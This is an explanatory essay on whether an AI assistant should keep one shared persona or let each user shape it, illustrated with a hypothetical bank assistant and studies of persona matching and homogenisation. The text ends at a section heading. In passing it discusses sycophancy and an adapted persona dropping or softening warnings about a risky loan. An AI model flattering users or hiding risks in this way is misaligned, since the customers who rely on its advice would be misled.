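# Should an AI Assistant Keep One Persona Across Users and Sessions?

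## What a persona is and the ways it can persist

An AI assistant is a program that converses with people to answer questions or do tasks for them. Nearly all assistants now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Most also have a persona, which is the name, voice, manner, stated background and values that the assistant presents as its own. Apple has Siri, Amazon has Alexa, and many banks and airlines give their customer-service assistants a first name and a way of talking.

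A deployer is a business that offers its customers an AI assistant. Deployers often use another company's model, but they design the persona themselves and have to decide how far it should persist. They could give every customer the same persona, let each customer shape their own, or start every conversation without one.

A bank might name its assistant Maya. In the simplest case, Maya has a shared persona, which means that every customer meets the same Maya in every session, or continuous conversation. Maya is brisk and friendly, explains overdraft fees the same way to a student and a retired judge, and sounds the same in March as in January. The British bank NatWest has run a similar assistant, Cora, for years and counted 10.8 million customer queries to it in 2023. Ulster Bank, part of the same group, also offers Cora and lets customers adjust its speed and reread old chats.

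The bank could instead let customers shape Maya. One customer renames it Gus and asks for bluntness. Another never touches the settings, but over some months the assistant adapts to her long, chatty messages by writing long, chatty replies. Both now have a user-shaped persona, though only the first customer chose it.

The bank could instead use a session-bound identity. It would drop the Maya persona and label the chat window "Assistant". Each session would start with no memory of earlier ones, so a customer who explained a disputed payment yesterday would have to explain it again today.

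The bank can also split the character, fixing Maya's values (give bad news about fees plainly, never push a loan the customer can't afford) and letting the customer choose the name, voice and manner. Gus and Maya then sound nothing alike but give the same warning about the same loan. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a method for generating synthetic conversations, offers a small working example. Its instructions to the model begin with "invariants" that hold whatever the user's profile suggests, and they limit the profile's influence to matters such as register (how casual or formal the reply is).

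Much the same choice came up earlier with service robots. In *Not Some Random Agent*, Reig, Luria and colleagues (2020) mocked up three robot designs. The first had one agent for everybody, the second hosted a separate agent that the service assigned to each customer, and the third let the customer's own "life agent" take over the robot when the customer arrived at a clinic, shop or hotel. Maya's four versions leave out this third option, in which the customer brings the persona and the bank only hosts it.

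### The parts of a persona

A deployer can set most parts of a persona separately. The name is the easiest to change. Listeners immediately guess a speaker's age, gender, social status and place of origin from the voice, according to Google's guide for developers, *Create a persona*. Manner covers tone, length, humor and formality. In Google's guide, designers choose four to six adjectives and then a character who embodies them, such as an idealized teller for a banking application.

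Designers have been most inventive with a persona's stated background. *Hey Google, Do You Have a Personality?* (Pradhan and Lazar, 2021) gives some examples. Google Assistant's designers imagined a young woman from Colorado, the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor, who had a history degree from Northwestern and had won $100,000 on a television quiz as a child. Yet Google's guide advises other developers to leave out gender and age, since these almost never define a persona. Even a shared persona can be designed for a particular kind of user. The designers of Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce made it an 18-year-old girl after finding that most of the users they wanted were young and female.

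Knowledge of the user is hard to classify as part of a persona. The fact that a customer gets paid on the 28th describes the customer rather than Maya, but in conversation it comes across as something Maya knows. The research vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) surveys two literatures, one that uses "persona" for a role someone gives the model and another that uses it for a profile of the user. Maya is a persona in the first sense, while the bank's information about its customer is a profile.

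The remaining part is values, meaning what the assistant will and won't do, and what it treats as important when a customer's wishes and interests conflict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by its consistent values. Its behavior can vary, much as one person may write formally at work and casually to friends. By that definition, Gus and Maya could be one persona because they share the same values. Pradhan and Lazar describe a persona as a fictional character that may have a name, an age, a job and a backstory, and by that description Gus and Maya seem to be two. Whether the split design keeps one persona or creates thousands therefore depends on which part of a persona one considers essential.

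An assistant can also have a persona without a name. One labeled only "Assistant" still has a tone and values, and Google's guide warns that users will project a persona onto an assistant whether or not its designers planned one.

### Across users, across sessions, across models

People who ask for a "consistent" assistant can mean three different things. A persona persists across users if two customers writing at the same moment meet the same character. It persists across sessions if one customer meets the same character on Monday and on Friday. It persists across model changes if the character stays the same when the deployer replaces the underlying language model. The shared Maya could have all three kinds of persistence, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse, but a bank could build any one without the others.

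The bank's characters would persist only across users if it rotated them daily, so that everyone got Maya on Monday and Tom on Tuesday, and discarded them all whenever it bought a new model. They would persist only across sessions if each customer had their own character, which returned week after week until the bank changed models and the settings didn't carry over.

It is easy to make a persona persist across models but not across sessions or users. The bank sends simple balance queries to a cheap model and mortgage questions to a stronger one. A customer who moves from one topic to the other talks to the same Maya throughout the chat, even though the model changes. Each new chat, with that customer or any other, has a new character.

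In 2024 NatWest announced Cora+, an upgrade developed with IBM that added generative AI to its existing assistant, Cora. In March 2025 the bank turned to OpenAI's technology for Cora, according to RTÉ's *NatWest seals milestone UK banking collaboration with OpenAI*. The assistant kept its name through both changes, but a deployer would have to check separately whether its manner and its values stayed the same.

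Philosophers have begun to draw the same distinctions. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts from the experience of reading an unfamiliar text and thinking that it sounds just like Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Loi argues that recognizing a character in this way doesn't identify the system that produced the text. The same character can appear in different systems, as when the bank replaces the model but keeps Maya. A system can also continue through a change of character, as when the bank rewrites Maya but keeps the model.

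On some accounts, the thing a customer talks to is narrower than either. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers identifies it as a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Two customers using the same Maya would then be talking to two entities with the same name. Loi also describes a proposal by Beckmann and Butlin on which such an entity does not survive a change of model, even if the conversation continues. A bank can still offer a recognizable Maya on these accounts, but "the same Maya" would mean only the same character, which is a weaker claim than customers may suppose.

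### How a persona is produced

Long before the bank is involved, a developer trains a model to predict text, which is called pre-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate what prediction requires with a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda believes and what David wants. After training on a vast range of documents, it can produce the words of many characters, real and invented.

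Next, in post-training, the developer gives one of those characters priority. The model receives dialogues between a user and a figure called the Assistant, and the developer adjusts the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human feedback, and training against a written specification of the model's behavior. Marks and colleagues propose that this training selects and refines a persona from the existing repertoire, though they are unsure how complete that explanation is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives a less reassuring account, in which the Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers and inherits its values from them. Either way, the bank buys a model that already has a default character, which will probably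 determine whatever the bank leaves unspecified about Maya.

The bank then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Maya's prompt might tell the model to use her name, write short sentences, never guess at a balance, and offer a human colleague on request. The prompt doesn't change anything inside the model, so the same model can answer as Maya for the bank and as somebody else for an airline at the same time. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the pattern of behavior that a model expresses from the prompt that elicits it. For example, the bank can ask for patience in the prompt, but the model has to produce the patient behavior.

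A bank could also train a model of its own to be Maya. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares training with prompting. Training is effective, but each new persona needs its own data and another round of training. Prompting needs no training, but it uses up some of the limited text a model can take in at once. Either might work for one shared Maya, but prompting is much more practical for a million versions, each tailored to one customer.

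But the prompt works only while the model is receiving it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced a failure in a personal agent named Paul, which ran on a Claude model. In February 2026, the agent began referring to Paul as someone else. The software around the model had sent the persona when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a two-turn reconstruction, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the conversation record stayed intact. Without the persona's instructions, the model's default identity could return. This fault differs from persona drift, in which an assistant moves away from its intended character during a conversation. It also shows that a persona's continuity depends partly on the software around the model, which has to supply Maya's instructions again at every turn.

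The last way a persona can persist is through memory. A language model doesn't retain anything between conversations by itself, so the deployer stores information about the user and supplies it in later sessions. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a technique that condenses stored observations into a paragraph about the user, adds the user's two most recent remarks verbatim, and puts the result in the system prompt. Because the paragraph is ordinary prose, the deployer can put it in any model's prompt and keep using it after replacing the model that wrote it.

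General assistants have moved quickly in this direction. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes OpenAI's 2025 expansion of ChatGPT's memory across sessions and Google's 2026 tools connecting Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos and YouTube. Users ask for some of this personalization, but *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) notes that providers may also infer preferences over time without users seeing it happen.

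When a customer writes to Maya on Friday, the bank's software sends the model the system prompt, the stored notes and the conversation so far, and the model returns the next reply.

### Personality and personalization

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data policy, uses two terms for what the bank is adjusting. FPF's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* defines personality as an assistant's human-like traits or character, from tone of voice to a full backstory, and personalization as adapting to one user's preferences, behavior, history or context. ChatGPT's menu of voices, with descriptions such as "Composed and direct", is an example of personality. An example of personalization is when Meta AI stores the fact that a user is vegan and leaves omelettes out of its next breakfast suggestion. FPF separates the two partly because, in American law and policy, personalization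 raises questions about privacy and data protection, while personality raises questions about how people relate to machines.

A persona and a memory of users can each exist without the other. The shared Maya has a personality even if the bank stores nothing about anyone. If the bank adds memory, Maya can mention that a customer's card was stolen in the spring and suggest a lower spending limit. This tailors the content of the answer to the customer without changing Maya's character.

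Changing Maya's character for a customer is different from storing facts about them. A stored fact is true or false, and the customer can ask the bank to correct or delete it. The customer has no comparable way to correct a manner that has grown warmer over six months, and may not have noticed the change. Customers who compare notes won't mind that Maya stores different facts about each of them. But if Maya warned one customer about a risky loan and didn't warn another because they dislike bad news, the second would have reason to complain.

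In practice, memory about a user can be hard to separate from the assistant's persona. FPF mentions a system that takes on an English accent because the user's internet address is in London, so personal data changes its personality. A subtler case is the sample profile in *Learning Dynamic User Personas*, which records that the user prefers replies with "minimal hedging". That note is only memory until it is added to the system prompt, where it changes the assistant's manner. If the model then leaves out doubts it would otherwise have expressed, the note has affected its values too.

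### Where the views part

Each version of Maya has its defenders, and much of their disagreement is factual. They disagree about whether a persona can stay consistent through long conversations and with determined users, and whether a familiar name leads people to rely on an assistant as much as its accuracy warrants or more. Customers can grow attached to a lasting persona, which has both benefits and risks, especially once the company wants to change it. Adaptation raises the worry about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Here they disagree about whether a deployer can let customers adjust the assistant's manner without also changing its answers.

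Other disagreements are about obligations, such as what a bank must disclose about the Maya persona if it sounds human, and who is responsible for a promise made by the Gus persona if the customer wrote part of its character.

People also disagree partly because they value different parts of a persona. Someone who thinks only the values must stay the same can give up the name without much regret. But if customers need to know whom they are dealing with, as others think, the name and manner matter too, and even renaming Maya is a loss.

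## The case for one persona for everyone

Three groups support a shared persona for somewhat different reasons. Service designers want customers to know what to expect from the assistant. AI companies such as Anthropic train a default character into their models because they think character affects how a model treats people. Some researchers who build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, want each agent to have a lasting identity. Only the designers need every customer to meet the same persona, so the other groups' arguments support only part of the case.

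### Predictability

According to the argument from predictability, people use an assistant better when they can predict what it will do. They learn to predict it mostly by using it, and what they learn stays useful only if the assistant stays the same. So the bank should keep Maya the same from one session to the next.

That argument would also justify giving each customer a private Maya that never changed. The case for one persona for everyone also depends on customers learning from each other. A woman who has used Maya for a year can tell her father that it never guesses at a balance and will pass him to a human colleague if he asks. If her father's assistant is Gus, which has different habits, her advice may be wrong. The bank's help pages could be wrong for the same reason.

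Testing is needed to show how consistent Maya can be. A steady manner could also mislead customers, who may assume that because Maya always sounds the same, it is equally accurate on every subject. Only trust experiments can establish whether they do assume this.

Maya can be predictable without using the same tone with everyone. In *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), Fu, Chen and colleagues describe a system for running AI characters that separates lasting "persona beliefs", which include traits, values and goals, from a temporary "persona state". The system works out the state from who the character is talking to, their relationship and what has just happened. A Maya built this way could be gentler with a customer closing a dead parent's account without changing its values. The paper's demonstration, which uses a television character's dialogue, shows that the system runs, but not that customers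 would find it predictable.

### Equal treatment

A bank owes customers in the same position the same information, the same warnings and the same access to a human. An assistant's persona affects all three. For example, an agreeable persona may soften a warning that a blunter one would give plainly. If the persona varies between customers, two people asking about the same loan may get different help. On this argument, the bank should give everyone the same persona.

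This argument is more convincing for values than for manner. A student who has never had a mortgage needs a longer explanation than a retired judge, so a Maya that was equally brisk with both would serve the student worse. A shared name also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since the underlying model could still respond differently to customers who write differently.

The bank could check by sending the same question from customers with different backgrounds. Pourdavood ran this kind of test on Claude Sonnet 4 in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (2026). Pourdavood turned 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. The model received each request once with no location and once from each of 12 countries. A second run of the same model scored the position each answer implied,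 and a human coder who rated 40 of the answers agreed closely with its scores.

The customer's country affected how Claude framed its advice, but the effect on Claude's positions was indistinguishable from zero for all 12 countries. This is encouraging for someone who wants equal treatment, though the test varied only country and not other traits such as income or dialect.

### Reputation

People decide whom to rely on partly from other people's experiences. They can combine those experiences only if they all concern something lasting that everyone can identify, and a shared name provides this. A shared name also gives the bank a reason to fix bad answers, because each one damages a name that all its customers know. On this argument, the bank should use the same Maya for every customer and keep it over time.

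*Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious version of the argument. It expects an internet where agents belonging to different people and companies find one another and hand over work. An agent choosing a partner would need the partner's track record, because the partner's description of its own abilities might be wrong. Without identity, the paper says, "every interaction starts from zero, every counterpart is a stranger". Its system gives each agent a public profile, a contact list and a memory that stores facts about the agent separately from facts about its user.

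Nie and colleagues' experiments tested a different claim, that agents learn from experience. On a set of 500 programming tasks, one model's success rate rose from 63.0% to 82.6% over 15 passes through the same tasks, as the system stored what had worked. In another test, a new agent passed 3.8% of tasks without stored experience and 23.5% with experience from earlier runs of the same benchmark. This result somewhat weakens the case for identity, because the experience helped an agent that had no history of its own. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no formal user studies of whether people perceive an agent as continuous.

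They also want agents to become distinct individuals through use. Two agents that began as copies would come to differ, much as Maya and Gus did. Their argument therefore supports persistence across sessions but not across users, and a customer could learn little from the reputation of another customer's assistant. The bank's version of the argument depends on persistence across both sessions and users.

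Even a shared reputation may be inaccurate. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people solved math problems alongside AI characters. One, Alice, understood the concepts but made arithmetic mistakes, while another, Charlie, calculated correctly but sometimes misunderstood the concepts. Participants rated Alice lower than Charlie on nearly every measure, possibly because arithmetic mistakes are easier to notice. If bank customers judge in the same way, Maya's reputation could suffer more if she adds up a list of payments incorrectly than if she gives a wrong explanation of how a mortgage works.

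A reputation can also attach to a persona's manner, which other people can copy. Loi notes that a human parodist can reproduce Claude's manner, and a fraudster could copy Maya's in a text message. The bank would have to teach customers to trust Maya only inside its own app, where the name is evidence of who is responsible.

### A common reference when something goes wrong

A shared persona helps customers, phone staff and engineers identify the same service when something goes wrong. Suppose a customer calls a bank and says, "Maya told me you'd waive the fee." If the bank's assistant is Maya for everyone, the staff know which service the customer means and roughly how it should have answered. They can also group the complaint with others about Maya and fees. If personas vary and the customer says "Gus told me", someone first has to find out what Gus is. A single persona also gives the bank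 fewer versions to test.

This argument's weak premise is that a shared name identifies a single thing. Maya may run on a different model in March than in January, with different instructions. To investigate the January promise, the bank needs a dated record of the model and instructions. Fu and colleagues' system keeps a similar record. It stores the evidence for each change to a persona, gives the change a version number and lets a reviewer reject it.

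A persona's name helps a bank's customers identify an earlier conversation, mainly when they didn't write down its reference number, and most of them probably didn't. A bank with good records could manage without a persona, since the number identifies a conversation more exactly than any name.

### Why Anthropic trains a default character

AI companies face the question before any bank that deploys their models does, because a model needs a default way of responding to people who disagree with each other. *Claude's Character* (2024) was an early public explanation of Anthropic's answer. Claude 3, released that year, was the first Claude model to receive "character training". Anthropic presented this training as part of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave well, and warned against seeing it as a product feature. It argued that a model's traits determine how it reacts to unfamiliar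 situations and to people with different values.

The post describes three alternatives. Claude could adopt the views of whoever it was talking to, which Anthropic called "pandering and insincere". It could hold centrist views, but those are still a particular set of views. Or it could claim to have no opinions, which would mislead people, because models pick up leanings in training whether or not anyone intends it. Anthropic chose instead to train Claude to be honest about its leanings and curious about other people's. It preferred broad traits to specific opinions, so that Claude could respond to a wide range of moral outlooks.

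To train these traits, researchers first listed them. Claude then generated possible user messages, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they matched the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train the model further, and researchers checked how each trait changed its behavior. One trait on the list was that Claude could not remember past conversations, so the early Claude was a shared persona without memory of them.

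Anthropic has since put more of its reasoning into a document it calls Claude's constitution. *Living constitutions* (2026), which compares the versions, reports that the first, from 2022, had fewer than 350 words. Later principles included choosing the least racist or sexist response, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer version. It described the earlier constitution as a list of standalone principles and said it now wanted models to understand the reasons behind the principles, so that they could apply them in situations no rule had anticipated.

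In a 2026 post introducing the persona selection model, Anthropic also argued that human-like behavior is the default result of current training and that it wouldn't know how to produce an assistant without it. If so, a developer can either choose a character deliberately or accept whatever emerges, which is a good argument for choosing. That doesn't mean every user should meet the same character, and *Claude's Character* left open whether models should have coherent characters or customizable ones.

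Anthropic's ideal also allows more variation than the word "character" may suggest. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character there, told the publication Big Technology that she likes the template of a "well-liked traveler" who adjusts to local customs without pandering. At the bank, this would keep Maya's values the same everywhere and let the manner vary, which is close to the split design.

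*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, questions whether a model should be like a person at all. Copies of a model running at the same time don't share memory, and many handle one small task without knowing what it is for. A human clerk at the bank who heard the same complaint from fifty customers would notice a pattern, but if fifty customers make that complaint to Maya in separate conversations, nothing will connect them unless the bank collects the complaints itself.

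### The homogeneity objection

The main objection to a shared persona is that it spreads its errors, tastes and opinions to all of the many people it talks to. A clerk who is wrong about pensions misleads some of the customers at one branch, and clerks elsewhere make different mistakes. If Maya is wrong about pensions, every customer who asks may hear the same mistake.

Much of this uniformity is desirable for a bank, which should have only one answer about overdraft fees. The objection is more serious for general assistants, which help people write and advise them on questions where reasonable people disagree.

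The evidence is strongest for writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, Sourati and colleagues examined 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more uniform but left the core content alone. In another, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but also made the stories more alike. These studies cover help from language models in general and don't compare one persona with many.

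Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, make that comparison mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, each writer has a preferred style and feels some pressure to write like the assistant. Repeated use takes the writer to

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

where λ is the strength of the pressure, from 0 to 1. Suppose one person would open 80% of letters formally, another 20%, and the assistant 50%. With λ at 0.5, the two writers end at 65% and 35%, so half the difference between them has gone. If the developer keeps retraining the shared assistant on its users' writing, the assistant's style may move, but the gap between the writers stays at 30 points. If each writer has an assistant that learns only from that writer, the same equations return them to 80% and 20%.

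The result depends on its assumptions, and Thejaswi and colleagues illustrate it only with simulated writers. It also covers only style, so people could write alike and still disagree.

Pourdavood provides evidence about the model's opinions but not about its users' opinions. Claude's answers to the survey were most like those of people in Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least like those of people in Libya. On most questions, its answers fell outside the range of all 90 countries in the comparison. Pourdavood deliberately chose questions that divide countries, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary matters, and the model tested was older than the 2026 constitution. Still, these results make the earlier finding look less encouraging for equal treatment. The father asking about his son gets much the same position wherever he lives, but that position comes from one part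 of the world. Whether he would adopt it depends on how persuasive assistants are.

### Whether separate personas would help

Defenders of the shared persona reply that personas customized by users usually run on the same model. If that model gets a pension rule wrong, the Maya and Gus personas will both give the wrong answer, so renaming the assistant doesn't protect the customer from the error.

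This reply is persuasive for factual errors, and even buying models from several companies might not help much. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites research finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and its own measurements are consistent with this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews research finding that people's writing also becomes more alike, even when they use different companies' models.

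Mentioning a country had no measurable effect on Claude's positions, but telling a model whose views to express can have a large effect. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's models gave answers similar to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Prompting the newer models of that time to reflect another culture brought their answers closer to local survey results for 71–81% of countries and territories.

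*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports the same effect, but with a limit. Prompts for a country's views worked best for countries such as India and China, which differ from English-speaking ones in many ways at once. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the prompts changed the answers a good deal without making them much more accurate. So a persona shaped by the user can have a different outlook from the default, but that outlook may be rather crude.

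The best experimental evidence on ideas comes from Kumar and colleagues, who also had people write essays with no AI, with one general assistant, or with a pair of assistants in specialized roles. AI help improved the essays, and the pair preserved more diversity of ideas across writers than the single assistant did. But the paired assistants differed in both role and underlying model, so we can't tell which difference mattered. If the roles preserved the diversity, a bank could get the same variety from a single model by changing its instructions. But letting customers turn Maya into Gus would make little difference if the variety came from using different models.

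## The case for personas shaped by each user

The case for user-shaped personas rests on what individual customers gain. The first argument is about fit. People differ in the manner that helps them, so any single manner will suit some of them badly. A customer who asked for bluntness may be better served by a blunt persona, even if it gets the same pension rule wrong as another persona. The second argument is about autonomy. Adults may decide how an assistant speaks to them, even if another manner would help them more. Experiments can test the claim about fit, and so far the results are mixed.

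### People differ in what they need

Suppose two customers each find a payment they don't recognize. One wants only the fraud team's phone number. The other has never disputed anything with a bank and wants some reassurance and an explanation of what will happen next. A good clerk would notice the difference within a minute. Maya's designers have to choose a manner in advance, and a compromise may please neither customer.

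The problem is harder in languages with formal and informal words for "you". In English, Maya can call everyone "you", but in French it has to choose between *tu* and *vous*, and in German between *du* and *Sie*. The informal one may seem friendly to one customer and presumptuous to another.

The cultural argument is that a default manner reflects its designers' taste, which users elsewhere have to put up with. The evidence is mostly about models' values and opinions, though, which lean toward those of a few Western countries. It is less clear whether their warmth or humor does too. The bank could set Maya's manner by country, but a country is a poor guide to what one customer prefers, so it would do better to ask the customer.

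Some customers can use an assistant only if it writes in a way that suits them. A blind customer's screen reader may read out the name of every emoji in a reply. Someone with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, may need short sentences and common words, and some autistic customers prefer literal statements to irony. These needs are probably the strongest argument for letting customers adjust an assistant. But they only support adjusting specific features, such as sentence length and emoji, because none of these customers needs a different persona.

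### The right to choose

Most adjustments to a persona are a matter of taste, and the stronger argument for allowing those is autonomy. Drivers can choose the voice of their satellite navigation without having to show that it gets them there faster. An assistant's manner likewise affects mainly the user. By this argument, a bank needs a reason to refuse a customer who wants its assistant to be sarcastic. It may have one if the sarcasm would obscure a warning about a loan, but otherwise the customer's preference is enough.

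The argument doesn't require customers to choose well. Small irritations also carry some weight, since a customer who dislikes Maya's cheerfulness is unlikely to change banks over it. In Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* (2026), Hasibur Rahman, who studies chatbot personalities, argues that as assistants move into finance and healthcare, people need to ask who decides an assistant's personality and whether users should have a say.

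### What companies let users change

In September 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT users keep the default style or pick Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI gives sample replies to a user who is worried because somebody read their message an hour ago and hasn't answered. The Efficient reply begins "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly one begins "Probably. But that's not a moral failing". The Professional style also uses workplace forms of address in languages that mark formality, which partly solves the problem of choosing between *tu* and *vous*.

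Users can also adjust narrower features. In December 2025, OpenAI added settings for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). These settings carry over to new chats and work alongside the chosen personality, custom instructions and memory, as OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains.

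OpenAI says it offers personalities so that users can choose the style that feels "most useful or enjoyable". It gives more practical reasons for custom instructions, in which users describe the tone and level of detail they want. *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's guide for people who use ChatGPT at work, lists less editing, less back-and-forth and more trust in the answers as benefits. A bank should be careful about the added trust, because using a customer's preferred tone doesn't make an answer more accurate.

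According to OpenAI, a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates and doesn't change its abilities or safety rules. But OpenAI's own examples suggest that it is hard to change the style of an answer without changing its content. When asked whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, ChatGPT answers "not really" with the Candid personality and "Possible but limited" with Efficient. OpenAI also describes Candid as pointing out risks and gaps clearly, which a user who picked Quirky for the jokes might want too.

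A persona that a user picks from a company's menu lasts only as long as the company keeps it there. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, list Listener and Nerd among the personalities OpenAI offered with GPT-5. Neither name was on the September 2026 menu.

Google's Gems, announced in 2024, are more open-ended. They are customized versions of Gemini, and FPF quotes Google's example of a user who asks for a running coach and tells it to be "positive, upbeat and motivating". This is close to letting a customer write Gus from scratch. Meta did the opposite in 2023, releasing 28 characters with backstories, so users chose among personas it had written.

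Memory also lets an assistant adapt to users in ways they may not have asked for. In July 2025, Microsoft introduced a memory feature for its workplace Copilot that stores preferences, working style and recurring topics. Meta AI can remember what users tell it to, but it can also pick up details from the conversation by itself.

### Early experiments on matching

If fit matters, an obvious approach is to give people an assistant like themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to like others who share their traits and attitudes, an effect called similarity-attraction. To test whether it extends to machines, researchers usually measure personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

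Nass and Lee (2001) varied cues such as pitch and speech rate in synthetic voices on a book-buying website, and found that extraverted users preferred an extraverted voice. *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022) reports that Nass and Lee found no similar effect for extraverted text. The result for text matters for Maya, which mostly writes.

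Shumanov and Johnson (2021), in *Making conversations with chatbots more personalized*, had better results with text. They analyzed more than 57,000 interactions with a commercial chatbot. They predicted customers' personalities from what they wrote and varied the chatbot's choice of words. Customers engaged more with the chatbot when its extraversion matched their own, and matching also improved sales in interactions where the customer stood to gain socially. But engagement and sales measure the seller's success, and a customer who buys more isn't necessarily better off.

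Other early results conflict with these. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) describes an experiment by Isbister and Nass in which people tended to favor a character whose personality complemented their own. It also cites Spagnolli and colleagues, who matched a text-based health assistant to its users and found no significant benefit.

Most of these studies relied on a single short conversation, but Völkel and colleagues had 34 participants use three stress-tracking chatbots for four days each. The chatbots asked about the same events but had scripts written to sound extraverted, average or introverted. At the end, 21 people ranked the extraverted chatbot first, seven the average one and six the introverted one. Participants often disagreed about the same features. Some praised the extraverted chatbot for being informal and friendly, while others found it "too informal" and "over-friendly".

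Yet participants' own personalities didn't predict which chatbot they wanted to use again. The study was too small to detect a weak effect, and it didn't fully test matching for introverts because participants rated the introverted chatbot about as extraverted as the average one (3.32 versus 3.41 out of 5). Still, 13 of the 34 participants preferred something other than the most popular design. That is a reason to let people choose for themselves, especially since the results cast doubt on using a personality test to predict their choice.

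Participants wrote about 52 words per stressful event to the introverted chatbot and about 36 to the average one, though most ranked the extraverted chatbot first. If longer entries make a stress diary more useful, the chatbot people like most may not be the one that helps them most.

### Newer experiments with language models

Rahman and Desai asked 150 American adults to plan a day in New York with one of three assistants. A prompt set all five of the assistant's personality traits low, medium or high, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Participants rated the medium assistant above the low one on all six measures, which included trust and enjoyment. They also rated it above the high one on likeability and perceived intelligence.

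They then calculated how closely each participant's personality matched the assistant's:

match = 1 − distance / √80

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of five scores, and √80 is the largest distance possible on their scales. A perfect match scores 1. Participants with closer matches tended to give higher ratings, with correlations from 0.23 for how human the assistant seemed to 0.30 for likeability.

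However, the medium assistant was also the closest match for most people. By this formula, someone with the sample's average scores would match the medium assistant at 0.80, the high one at 0.62 and the low one at 0.34. Participants may have liked the medium assistant because it was moderate rather than similar to them. When Rahman and Desai controlled for which assistant people had used, the match explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was barely significant. Its contribution to enjoyment and likeability wasn't significant.

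These results support making Maya moderate at least as much as they support offering Gus. Smit Desai told Northeastern Global News that nobody likes "a try-hard" and that several popular models the team tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had many traits set high by default.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) tested matching the AI to the user on personality and on opinion in the same experiment. A thousand people in Britain spent a few minutes with GPT-5 discussing a contested subject, such as higher taxes on the rich. A prompt made the model extraverted or introverted and told it which side to argue.

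Matching the model's personality to the user's did not work. Introverts and extraverts trusted the extraverted model about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extraverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it harder to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. Another possible explanation is that people have got used to outgoing assistants.

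Matching users' opinions worked much better than matching their personalities. People found a model that shared their view more trustworthy, competent and warm. In a joint analysis, the standardized coefficient for trust was 0.22 for matching opinions and −0.07 for matching personality. (A coefficient of 0.22 means that trust was 0.22 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of closer match.) This complicates the argument from fit, because people like agreement even when they are wrong, and an assistant that tried to match users' opinions could become sycophantic.

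Ratings like these measure impressions of an assistant, but Ju and Aral also measured the quality of people's work. In 2024, they had 1,258 Americans spend 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank with an AI partner running on GPT-4o. They randomly set each of the partner's five traits high or low, and a separate group rated the 7,266 advertisements.

Despite the paper's title, its three largest effects came from pairings that made the work worse. Quality fell most, by 0.39 standard deviations, when extraverted people worked with a conscientious AI, and it fell by 0.29 when conscientious people worked with an agreeable one. Some similar pairs did well, such as extraverted people with an extraverted AI, who wrote better text. But neither similarity nor difference explained the overall pattern, and Ju and Aral acknowledge that they couldn't fully predict which pairings would help.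 The AI pushed back slightly less in the three worst pairings, which may partly explain the drop in quality.

The pairings had no statistically significant effect on how well people felt they had worked with their partner, although the study could have missed small effects. A customer choosing from a menu might therefore be unable to tell that a different manner would produce better work. This gives us less reason to expect customers to choose the manner that suits them best, but their right to choose doesn't depend on whether they do.

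These experiments don't test the cultural argument, because the participants in all four studies from 2022 onward were American or British English speakers. They also don't test choice directly, because the researchers assigned the personas. Völkel and colleagues came closest by letting people try all three personas before ranking them.

### Chosen and inferred personas

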